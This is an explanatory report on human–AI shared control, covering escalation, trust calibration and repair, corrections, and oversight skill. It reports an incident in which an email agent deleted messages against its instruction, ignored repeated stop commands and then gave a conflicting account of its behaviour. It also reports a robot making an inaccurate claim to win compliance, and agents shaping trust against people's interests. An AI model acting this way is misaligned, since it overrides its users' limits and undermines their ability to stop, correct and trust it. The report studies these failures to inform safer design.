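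Suppose that the human's decision is worth 90, the agent's is worth 70, and each minute of waiting reduces the value by 1. The human has a 60 percent chance of answering within five minutes, and if they answer, they take two minutes. H(5)A is then worth 0.6 × (90 − 2) + 0.4 × (70 − 5) = 78.8, which is more than the 70 the agent would get by deciding at once. If the human has only a 20 percent chance of answering, H(5)A is worth 69.6, and the agent may as well decide at once.

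The agent could also postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if five minutes pass without an answer. This subtracts 3 from the value of the outcome, but waiting during the postponement loses nothing more, and the human has a 75 percent chance of answering in that time. An answer is then worth 90 − 5 − 3 = 82, and the agent's own decision is worth 62. The whole strategy is worth 0.6 × 88 + 0.4 × (0.75 × 82 + 0.25 × 62) = 83.6. Postponing helps here only because the agent does it once. Fifty postponements would subtract 150, more than the decision could be worth.

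The version of Friday that planned in this way ran around the clock for months and made many thousands of decisions about when to keep or give up control. Scerri and colleagues report that these decisions were consistently sensible. In separate experiments, the agent kept more decisions for itself as the penalty for passing them on rose, as expected. More surprisingly, it acted most independently when the penalty for postponing was either very low or very high. Perhaps the agent has less need of the human when it can postpone with little penalty, and no time to wait for them when the penalty is high.

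Some users wanted guarantees, such as always making the final decision on certain matters. The researchers let them set constraints that forbade or required particular actions regardless of the calculation's result. This is a sensible precaution because the calculation depends on estimates of the harm an action could do, and Friday's early mistakes came partly from ignoring that harm.

Mirsky and colleagues recommend this work to designers of language-model agents, whose users often say what result they want but not which decisions they want to keep. The options they list for an agent include acting, asking, waiting, interrupting, refusing and transferring control. The table applies most of these options to the flood search and adds the safe state from the handover rule.

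| Choice | When it makes sense | In the flood search |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The agent is likely to succeed, or can easily undo a mistake | It sends a drone to the next street |
| Ask | One missing fact would change its next step, and the person can answer in time | It asks whether a barn is inside the search area |
| Wait | Better information will arrive before the delay costs much | A drone circles until the smoke clears |
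| Refuse | The action would break a limit that the person has set | It will not take a shortcut through the helicopter's route |
| Transfer control | The person is more likely to succeed and has time to understand | It gives the operator the camera over a blurred roof |
| Seek a safe state | Neither side is likely to succeed in time | It lands the drone on high ground |

Mirsky and colleagues also propose that the software keep a record of who is responsible for each part of the work and what each side has promised to do. If a step fails, the system can then identify and involve whoever is affected. Without such a record, an agent may simply retry the language model call.

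### How people share decisions with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how authority shifts when users choose how much to give an agent. In late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approval, in which the agent doesn't ask before each action, in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

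Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted. According to Anthropic, beginners approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In 2025, Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed a scale with five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. On that scale, users move from "operator" toward "observer" as they gain experience.

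This could be a good way to avoid approval fatigue, but the figures don't show that the interruptions come in time. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And because Claude Code asks for approval by default, some of the change may come from people finding the setting that turns those requests off.

The agent also gives up control on its own initiative, by stopping to ask. Anthropic's statement that it does so "more than twice as often" has caused some confusion because the phrase is used for two different comparisons. In the body of the study, Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A summary point in The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), is that on the most complex tasks, the agent stops to ask more than twice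 as often as people interrupt it. Both can be true, but only the comparison between tasks suggests that the agent has some sense of when a task is too hard for it, since an agent that asked constantly, whatever the task, could also ask more often than people interrupt.

Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping. These were the most common:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
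|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
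| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The agent asked for approval in only about one in nine of its stops. In a third, it handed back a choice about the direction of the work, which a person can't make with a yes-or-no approval. People most often interrupted because they knew something the agent didn't. A good question might have brought out some of this knowledge earlier, but Anthropic didn't measure whether the agent asked at the right moments, and it concedes that some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

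People seem to supervise complex work less closely than simple work. On Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build agents, a human was involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Some decline is natural, since it is hard to approve every step of a long task. Anthropic therefore argues against rules that require human approval of every action, and says that what matters is whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic sells such agents, and most of the evidence comes from programming, where people can test the result before they use it.

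A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A single level of automation would describe this poorly, because the agent leads in execution but not in planning.

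The follow-up also gives weak evidence about p_H. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15 percent with an expert user ended in a success that could be confirmed from the record, compared with 4 percent with a novice. "Expert" here means someone who seemed to know the task's subject, whatever their job. The comparison adjusts for differences in the type and value of the work, but people who know a subject may still choose problems that are easier to rescue. If the difference is real, an agent that gets stuck should be readier to hand over to an expert. A novice may need an explanation or a different helper.

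### Passing on the doubtful cases

A company that screens millions of posts for harmful content can't have people decide case by case when to step in. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) automated that decision in *LLM Performance Predictors*. A language model judges whether a post breaks a rule, and can answer yes, no, "not enough evidence" or "the rule is unclear". A small statistical model then estimates the chance that the answer is right, based on the token probabilities, the language model's stated confidence and whether it chose one of the two uncertain answers. If the estimate falls below a threshold, a human reviewer takes the case.

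The researchers put the cost of a review at about 0.64 times the cost of an undetected error and assume that the reviewer is always right (p_H = 1). Under the handover rule, a review is then worthwhile if the chance of an error exceeds about 64 percent.

They tested the system with GPT-4o-mini on about 900 judgments of short texts, of which 150 were wrong. They report that it cut costs by 71 percent compared with the best simpler method, which used only token probabilities. This figure needs correcting because their formula adds a cost for every error the system misses and subtracts the same amount for every error it catches, so an error that moves from missed to caught counts twice. The table counts each error once. The number of errors caught is calculated from the paper's accuracy scores, and the last column is in units of the cost of one undetected error.

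| Method | Cases sent to people | Errors caught | Reported cost | Cost with each error counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every answer | 0 | 0 | $127 | 150 |
| Best simpler method | 331 | 117 | $132 | 245 |
| Bachar and colleagues' method | 148 | 105 | $38 | 140 |

The method is still much better than the simpler one, because it catches nearly as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. But it costs only about 7 percent less than having no reviewers, because each review is expensive. If an undetected error cost five times as much as a review, the method would cost about 75, half the 150 of trusting every answer. A predictor of errors is therefore most useful where mistakes are expensive compared with the reviewer's time. On a harder set of videos in twelve languages, the method helped with some language models and made little or no difference with others.

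The company can also use the two uncertain answers to decide where to send a case. If evidence is missing, for instance because a video frame is ambiguous, the case goes to a senior reviewer. If the rule is unclear, the company can rewrite the rule or retrain the model, which settles similar future cases. With only a single percentage, the company would send both cases to the same reviewer. Removing the two answers from the predictor raised costs with several language models, so they carry useful information. Bachar and colleagues didn't test whether routing cases by reason leads to better decisions or better rules.

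*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) instead looks for doubt in the disagreement between several agents that judge the same post from different perspectives. It checks separately whether the agents reach the same conclusion and whether they give similar reasons, which makes four combinations. For example, a vote count would show full agreement if two agents both wanted to remove a post, even if one saw a threat and the other saw a slur. On the test data, these combinations were better at identifying posts that human annotators disagreed about than the amount of disagreement between agents alone. The method has not yet been tested with reviewers, who might find such posts just as hard as the agents do.

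### When the person says stop

So far, the agent has mostly been the one giving up control. A person also needs to be able to take control back, and in 2026 Summer Yue found that she couldn't. Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on making AI systems do what people want. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent not made by Meta, on her own Mac mini to manage her personal email.

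She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it filled the agent's context window, the most text a language model can take into account at once. The software then shortened the earlier text to make room, a process called compaction, and Yue says her instruction got lost. The agent began to trash and archive hundreds of emails.

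Yue saw this on her phone and told the agent to stop. Root.cz's *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě* quotes three messages from her screenshots, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", while Tom's Hardware reports two. The agent carried on, so she had to run to the computer and shut down its processes.

Compaction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it kept going after she told it to stop, since those messages were new. Nobody has published a confirmed reason. The agent may not have read incoming messages until it finished its current batch, or it may have read them and continued. Some commenters said OpenClaw has a built-in command that works only if the user sends the single word "stop". If they are right, Yue's longer messages may have reached the language model as ordinary text. She had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in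 the agent's settings, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she may have missed something.

Whatever the cause, the only channel that worked was one that didn't depend on the agent's cooperation. The driver of the Tempe car had two such channels within reach, the steering wheel and the brake pedal, but Yue's was in another room. A stop button for an agent should bypass the language model and act on the program that runs it. The button should work from wherever the person gives orders, and it shouldn't depend on an exact phrase, because frightened people don't choose their words carefully.

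The person also needs to know whether the agent has stopped. A reply of "stopped" doesn't prove that it has, so the interface should show whether emails are still disappearing. Limiting the agent's speed also helps, because even a good stop button takes time to reach. An agent that trashes two emails a second gets through 120 in the minute it takes someone to notice and run to the computer. If it has to pause after every 20, the person loses at most 20 before getting a chance to object.

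Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent said yes, and that it had violated the instruction. This conflicts with Yue's account, in which compaction had removed the instruction. The agent may have been agreeing with the reminder in her question. It promised not to do it again and wrote the rule into a memory file, which compaction doesn't alter. That makes the rule harder to lose, but the agent still has to follow it. If Yue had given the agent read-only access to her email, it couldn't have deleted anything, whether or not it remembered her instruction.

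## How do people and agents revise what they expect of each other?

Summer Yue's email agent followed her instruction for weeks on a small test inbox, then disobeyed it on a large one. What she had learned about the agent held only for small inboxes. People form expectations of an agent from experience, and have to revise them when it fails, improves or changes. An agent whose plans depend on what a person will do also has to revise its expectations of that person.

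### Appropriate reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is the attitude that an agent will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. Reliance is a behavior, such as leaving the autopilot on. Appropriate reliance means using an agent's work when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. People can rely on an agent too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

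Lee and See judge trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Trust is well calibrated if it matches what the system can do. It has good resolution if large differences in capability lead to large differences in trust. It is specific if it attaches to a particular function or situation instead of the whole system.

People can lose trust in one part of an automated system without losing trust in the rest. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large but constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand.

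How often people override an agent doesn't show by itself whether their reliance is appropriate. In the question-answering experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), only 7.7 percent of final answers differed from both of the AI answers available. The teams got 81.7 percent of the questions right, while people alone got slightly more than a third. Always picking the better of the AI answers would have got about three quarters right. People sometimes dropped a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI, but overriding it more often would probably have made the results worse.

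### What twenty missions show

In the flood search, suppose that the agent has succeeded in 18 missions and failed in 2. Before the first mission, the operator considered every success rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After s successes and f failures, the expected reliability is

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

This gives 19/22, or 0.86. The agent then reports that both failures happened in fog and all the successes in clear weather, so the operator can keep a separate count for each condition.

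| Record | Expected reliability | Range with 95 percent probability |
|---|---|---|
| All missions: 18 successes, 2 failures | 0.86 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| Clear weather: 18 successes, no failures | 0.95 | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Fog: no successes, 2 failures | 0.25 | 0.01 to 0.71 |

The agent has failed no more often than before, but the operator now knows where to rely on it. She can let it search alone in clear weather and check its work in fog. The estimate for fog is still very uncertain, and a single success there would raise it from 0.25 to 0.40.

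She should also check the reported cause, since agents often guess at reasons. Weather records can confirm the fog. If only two of the 20 missions were in fog, the chance that both failures would happen on those two by luck is 1 in 190. But an agent that looks through 20 conditions of this kind, such as low battery or a new map, has about a 10 percent chance of finding one that fits by luck.

People can adjust how much they rely on an AI when they are told about its weaknesses. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), researchers described to participants groups of cases in which an AI system tended to fail. On two tasks, judging reviews and identifying birds, accuracy rose because participants overrode the AI where it failed systematically and relied on it more elsewhere, where it was more accurate. The researchers had not expected the increased reliance.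 The descriptions didn't help on another task, where people were already about 90 percent accurate, because participants caught the AI's errors without them. *AI, Take the Wheel* recommends showing an AI's successes and failures by subject as they accumulate during the work, instead of giving a fixed summary at the start.

### Why reliance lags behind performance

Trust changes gradually after a fault and recovers gradually after a repair. Lee and See describe this as inertia and report that a first-order differential equation fits it. A simple equation of this type is

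dT/dt = (R − T) / τ

where T is trust, R is the reliability the person observes, and τ is the time it takes to close about 63 percent of the gap between them. If τ is ten missions and the agent's reliability drops from 90 to 50 percent, trust will still be at about 65 percent ten missions later. In one set of experiments, a model of this kind explained between 60 and 86 percent of the variation in operators' reliance.

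Some delay is sensible, because one failure may be bad luck. Even a person who counts perfectly will adjust late if she doesn't know that something has changed. If the agent from the example starts failing half the time, after 20 more missions its overall record is 28 successes and 12 failures. The formula gives 0.69, though the true rate is now 0.50. If she knew when the change happened, she could start a new count and get 0.50.

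How much people rely on a system also affects what they can observe about it. An operator who switches to manual control no longer sees how well the automation would have done, so she may not notice that it has improved. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust doesn't fully recover after a repair. People also check a highly trusted system less often and can miss its occasional faults. Two operators with slightly different first impressions may therefore end up with very different levels of trust, because one uses the system and sees it work while the other never tries it. A designer could counter this by letting an agent run in the background and showing what it would have done.

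People sometimes lower their trust too much after a bad result. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) studied a system that was more accurate than its users on average. When users followed its advice but would have done better on their own, they trusted it less on the next task, and their own performance fell. This finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs confirming. Self-confidence also affects how people respond to errors. Lee and See describe a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were more confident of finding their own way.

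### Early and late errors

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested whether users' trust depends on when a system makes its errors. They recruited 116 people, some with at least a year of university coursework in entomology and others with little or no knowledge of it. Each participant reviewed 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods with labels from a simulated classifier, 19 of them right and 21 wrong. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five pictures.

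Experienced participants who saw the errors first trusted the system less on average than any other group. Those who saw the correct labels first adjusted their trust the most as the errors appeared. For novices, the order made little difference, apparently because they couldn't recognize many of the errors. An expert can therefore dismiss a system after early errors, while a novice may not notice them. The experiment included 21 mistakes in a row, which real agents rarely make, and it measured participants' ratings, not whether they used the system.

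People can start relying less on a model without rating it lower, and a survey would miss that change. In the first experiment of *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), participants corrected a model that made its mistakes in different orders. The order had at most a limited effect, but people who saw many failures early seemed to rely less on the model's outputs, particularly for difficult images. Their ratings of its accuracy and of their trust in it didn't differ between the orders (p = 0.909).

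A rating can also recover without any improvement in performance. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), ratings of a bathing robot fell when it began making errors, then returned almost to their starting level while the errors continued. People may have decided that the errors were harmless, which would be reasonable, or they may just have got used to them. By contrast, *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which behavior changed without following trust. When participants saw why route-planning software proposed redirecting a drone, they complied twice as often, and the earlier link between their trust and their compliance disappeared. Because they could assess the reason, they may have had less need to rely on a general feeling about the software.

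### Can an apology restore reliance?

In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) measured whether people chose to follow a robot in an emergency. Participants first followed the robot through a simulated office to a meeting room. The robot either went straight there or took a detour through another room. A fire alarm then sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the robot to an unmarked exit or follow the signs to another exit about as far away.

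After an efficient trip, 71 percent followed the robot, compared with 24 percent after a detour. Some of the robots that had taken a detour tried to win people back, at one of two moments:

| Message | When the robot gave it | Did more people follow than after a detour alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Apology for the slow trip | On arrival at the meeting room | No significant increase |
| Promise to guide better next time | On arrival at the meeting room | No significant increase |
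| Apology for the slow trip | During the emergency | Yes |
| Promise to guide better this time | During the emergency | Yes |
| "This exit is closer" | During the emergency | Yes |
| Empty speech bubble | During the emergency | No significant increase |

*When Should a Robot Apologize?* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) reports that, in this research, 40 percent of people followed the robot after an immediate apology or promise, and 79 percent did when it came during the emergency. Timing clearly mattered for the promise, but the direct comparison for the apology was not significant (p = 0.089). Robinette and colleagues excluded the 29 percent of participants who could not identify the robot's message afterwards, so the results apply only to people who noticed it.

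These messages restored reliance on the robot but did not make that reliance appropriate. The robot had given no new evidence that it was a good guide, and nobody checked its claim that its exit was closer, which was inaccurate. A designer who used such messages without improving the robot would be getting people to follow a machine they had good reason to doubt.

The effect of a mistake may also depend on how real the danger feels. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), another study by Robinette and colleagues, used a staged emergency. According to I-Connect007, every volunteer followed the robot, however badly it had performed before. The researchers suspect that people under time pressure saw it as an authority figure. If so, the 24 percent in the simulation is a poor guide to how many people would refuse to follow a bad robot out of a building.

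Studies that rely on ratings find that trust partly recovers after a robot fails. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust was 65.3 at the start, 76.5 after a robot delivered material successfully and 57.0 after it failed. After the robot apologized and showed a sad face, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44 percent of the loss. In a second task the robot failed again, and trust recovered 38 percent of the loss after it apologized.

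*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews studies in which apologies, explanations and promises stopped repairing trust as failures accumulated, and in which a broken promise reduced trust more than a failure after a simpler repair. The type of failure also affects how well a repair works. In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people played a competitive game with a robot that broke a promise. According to *When Robots Say No* (2025), the study found that an apology can help when people attribute the error to a lack of competence. The same paper describes a navigation study in which blaming outside factors repaired trust best, though this is useful to the team only if outside factors really were to blame.

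The content of an agent's message after a failure matters more than its tone to someone deciding when to use the agent again. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives sample messages for a robot that has delivered to the wrong room. In one, the robot apologizes and promises that it won't happen again. In another, it explains that a smudge on the cameras confused the system and that a staff member has cleaned the lens. Only the explanation helps the user revise their expectations, because it gives a cause, a fix that somebody can verify, and a sign to look for next time.

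### What the agent should know about the person

Trust between people is mutual because each can notice how much the other trusts them and adjust. Lee and See point out that trust between people and automation lacked this symmetry. An agent that keeps estimates of its partner could provide some of it.

The agent can also use counts to revise what it expects of the operator. If she accepts 95 percent of its reports in both clear weather and fog, she relies on it about the right amount in clear weather but far too much in fog. The agent then has a reason to add a warning in fog but not in clear weather. It can also estimate her skill with the reliability formula. If she has correctly identified 8 of 10 blurred shapes, her expected success rate is 9/12, or 0.75. The agent's own rate in fog is 0.25, so it should send her the blurred pictures when she has time.

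A reviewer's workload is harder to estimate. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list possible signs that her attention is fading in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. She may spend less time on each review while approving as many as before, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Neither sign is conclusive, since a reviewer also speeds up as she gets better at the job. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking these signs is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge performance, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to satisfy it.

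Mirsky and colleagues recommend that an agent store its beliefs about a person explicitly, along with each belief's evidence and uncertainty. The agent should also check whether a belief is still current, since "the operator is busy" may be out of date in five minutes, while "the operator knows this valley" will stay true.

*Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) presents a model that lets a robot account for a person's trust when it plans. The robot cannot observe trust directly, so it infers it from whether the person lets it act or steps in. It then chooses actions by their effect on the team's results over the whole task, including their effect on trust. In the test task, clearing a table, the robot can move plastic bottles first so that the person has seen it succeed before it reaches for a wine glass, which is riskier to move. The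 model improved the team's performance in experiments with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot. The results also suggested that maximizing trust does not necessarily improve the team's performance.

A robot that arranges its work to gain trust could also use that ability against the person's interests. Starting with the bottles is harmless because it gives the person real evidence at low risk, though how a robot handles bottles is only limited evidence of how it handles glass. Mirsky and colleagues add that an agent can model how its behavior affects what people delegate to it, but should not let gaining more autonomy replace respecting the limits a user has chosen.

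### What does a correction apply to?

People also revise an agent's behavior directly, by correcting it. Mirsky and colleagues point out that a correction may concern a single action, a mistaken idea of the goal, a general preference or the limits of what the agent may do. In the flood search, the operator might say "Don't send the drone there" to make any of these four corrections.

| What she means | What the agent should change | How long the change should last |
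|---|---|---|
| Action: a crane is blocking that street | This drone's route | Until the crane has gone |
| Goal: we are looking for people, not mapping damage | The whole search plan | The rest of the mission |
| Preference: houses usually come before fields | How it ranks possible targets | Later missions too, unless she says otherwise |
| Limit: no flights over the hospital without my approval | What it may do without asking | Until she lifts the limit |

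Some misreadings of a correction do more harm than others. An agent that treats the crane as a permanent limit will take unnecessary detours, but one that treats the hospital rule as advice about a single flight will break the rule on the next. When the meaning is unclear, the agent can follow the stricter reading for now and ask whether the correction applies only today. The software that controls the drones can then enforce the limit, so it holds even if the language model fails to track the conversation.

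An agent may also have no way to represent what it is being taught. If its planner considers only distance and battery level, it can't learn that low flights frighten evacuees. It might respond to a correction by avoiding one street, without learning the reason for the correction. Mirsky and colleagues want agents to recognize such cases. The agent could then tell the operator that it has no setting for noise.

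They also call for long-term evaluations of whether agents retain corrections and how much correcting people have to do. Finding the rule in a memory file, as in Yue's case, isn't enough. A better test would repeat the situation in a later session, then change the details while keeping the reason for the correction, and then present a case where the correction shouldn't apply. The last step would catch an agent that applies a correction too broadly, such as by avoiding every hospital in the country.

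### When an update changes the agent

Lou and colleagues note that language-model agents can change suddenly when a developer updates the model. Users' expectations are then based on the old version. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update can make an AI system more accurate but still make the team perform worse, because people learn where a system fails. If an update fixes some errors and introduces others, they will keep checking the system where it used to fail and trusting it where it now fails.

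In an invented example of 100 missions, 60 are over land in clear weather, 20 are in fog and 20 are over water. The operator succeeds in 80 percent of the missions she takes over, whatever the conditions. She has learned to take over in fog, where the old agent usually failed.

| | Clear, over land | Fog | Over water | Agent alone | Team if she takes over in fog | Team if she takes over on water |
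|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent's success rate | 95% | 25% | 95% | 81 of 100 | 92 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Updated agent's success rate | 95% | 95% | 40% | 84 of 100 | 81 of 100 | 92 of 100 |

The update raises the agent's successes from 81 to 84, but the team's successes drop from 92 to 81 if the operator keeps her old habit. She can get the team back to 92 by switching to the missions over water, but first she has to find out that the agent's weakness has moved there. If she counts only her own experience, the agent's long record of success over water will hide the new failures for some time.

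A notice that an agent has improved would therefore be more useful if it listed the kinds of task where results have changed, so that the user can start a new count for those and keep the old one for the rest. Bansal and colleagues also propose penalizing new errors during retraining. The agent may lose some accuracy, but its weak spots stay where users expect them.

### Does overseeing agents erode the skill to oversee them?

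Mitchell and colleagues argue that a person's own ability also changes as she learns about the agent, because long use of agents wears down the skills needed for oversight. They extend Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which is close to Endsley's conundrum but also covers the skill that operators lose.

The argument has three steps. First, agents produce plans, actions and reasoning faster than anyone can review them, so people rely on shortcuts. In a study of experienced developers that Mitchell and colleagues cite, some treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Second, these shortcuts give users less practice at searching for evidence and solving problems, so they lose skill, and beginners may never acquire it. Third, model developers may use people's approvals to train the next model. If tired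 reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favor confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even rarer.

The evidence is strongest for the first step, where many studies find that people accept wrong suggestions or stop reading requests closely. Mitchell and colleagues support the claim of lasting skill loss with research on deskilling, users' own reports, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. But brain activity during assisted writing doesn't show whether someone has become worse at supervising an agent. To find out, researchers would have to test the same people without assistance before and after months of use, and compare them with people who had worked unaided. The training loop is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

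Some findings suggest that people miss failures through lack of attention rather than lack of skill. Lee and See describe experiments in which people with several tasks often missed failures of reliable automation, and experienced pilots did no better than novices. When monitoring was the only task, people caught almost all the failures. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, which suggests that use doesn't simply make people passive, though it doesn't show that they catch more errors.

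Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must follow as they happen. They think better explanations and logs would help, but that people who are tired or out of practice won't use them well. They also doubt that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, partly because training on users' preferences relies on those users judging carefully. Their first reply is the weakest, because people may still adapt to a harder task, only more slowly.

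People and organizations can guard against skill loss without first settling how large it is. Reviewers can write down their own judgment before they see the agent's, so that they don't simply adopt it. Organizations can rotate people between assisted and unassisted work, and plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. If a reviewer finds 8 of 10 planted errors one month and 4 of 10 a few months later, her expected detection rate has fallen from 0.75 to 0.42, and she may need a break or more practice.

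An older experiment suggests that some of the loss is easy to reverse. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, participants monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks. Some took over the monitoring by hand for 10 minutes and were then substantially better at detecting failures of the automation. Ten minutes is too short to relearn a skill, so the practice probably renewed their attention. A programmer who has stopped writing code would need much longer, which is why Mitchell and colleagues want people to do the underlying task regularly without AI.
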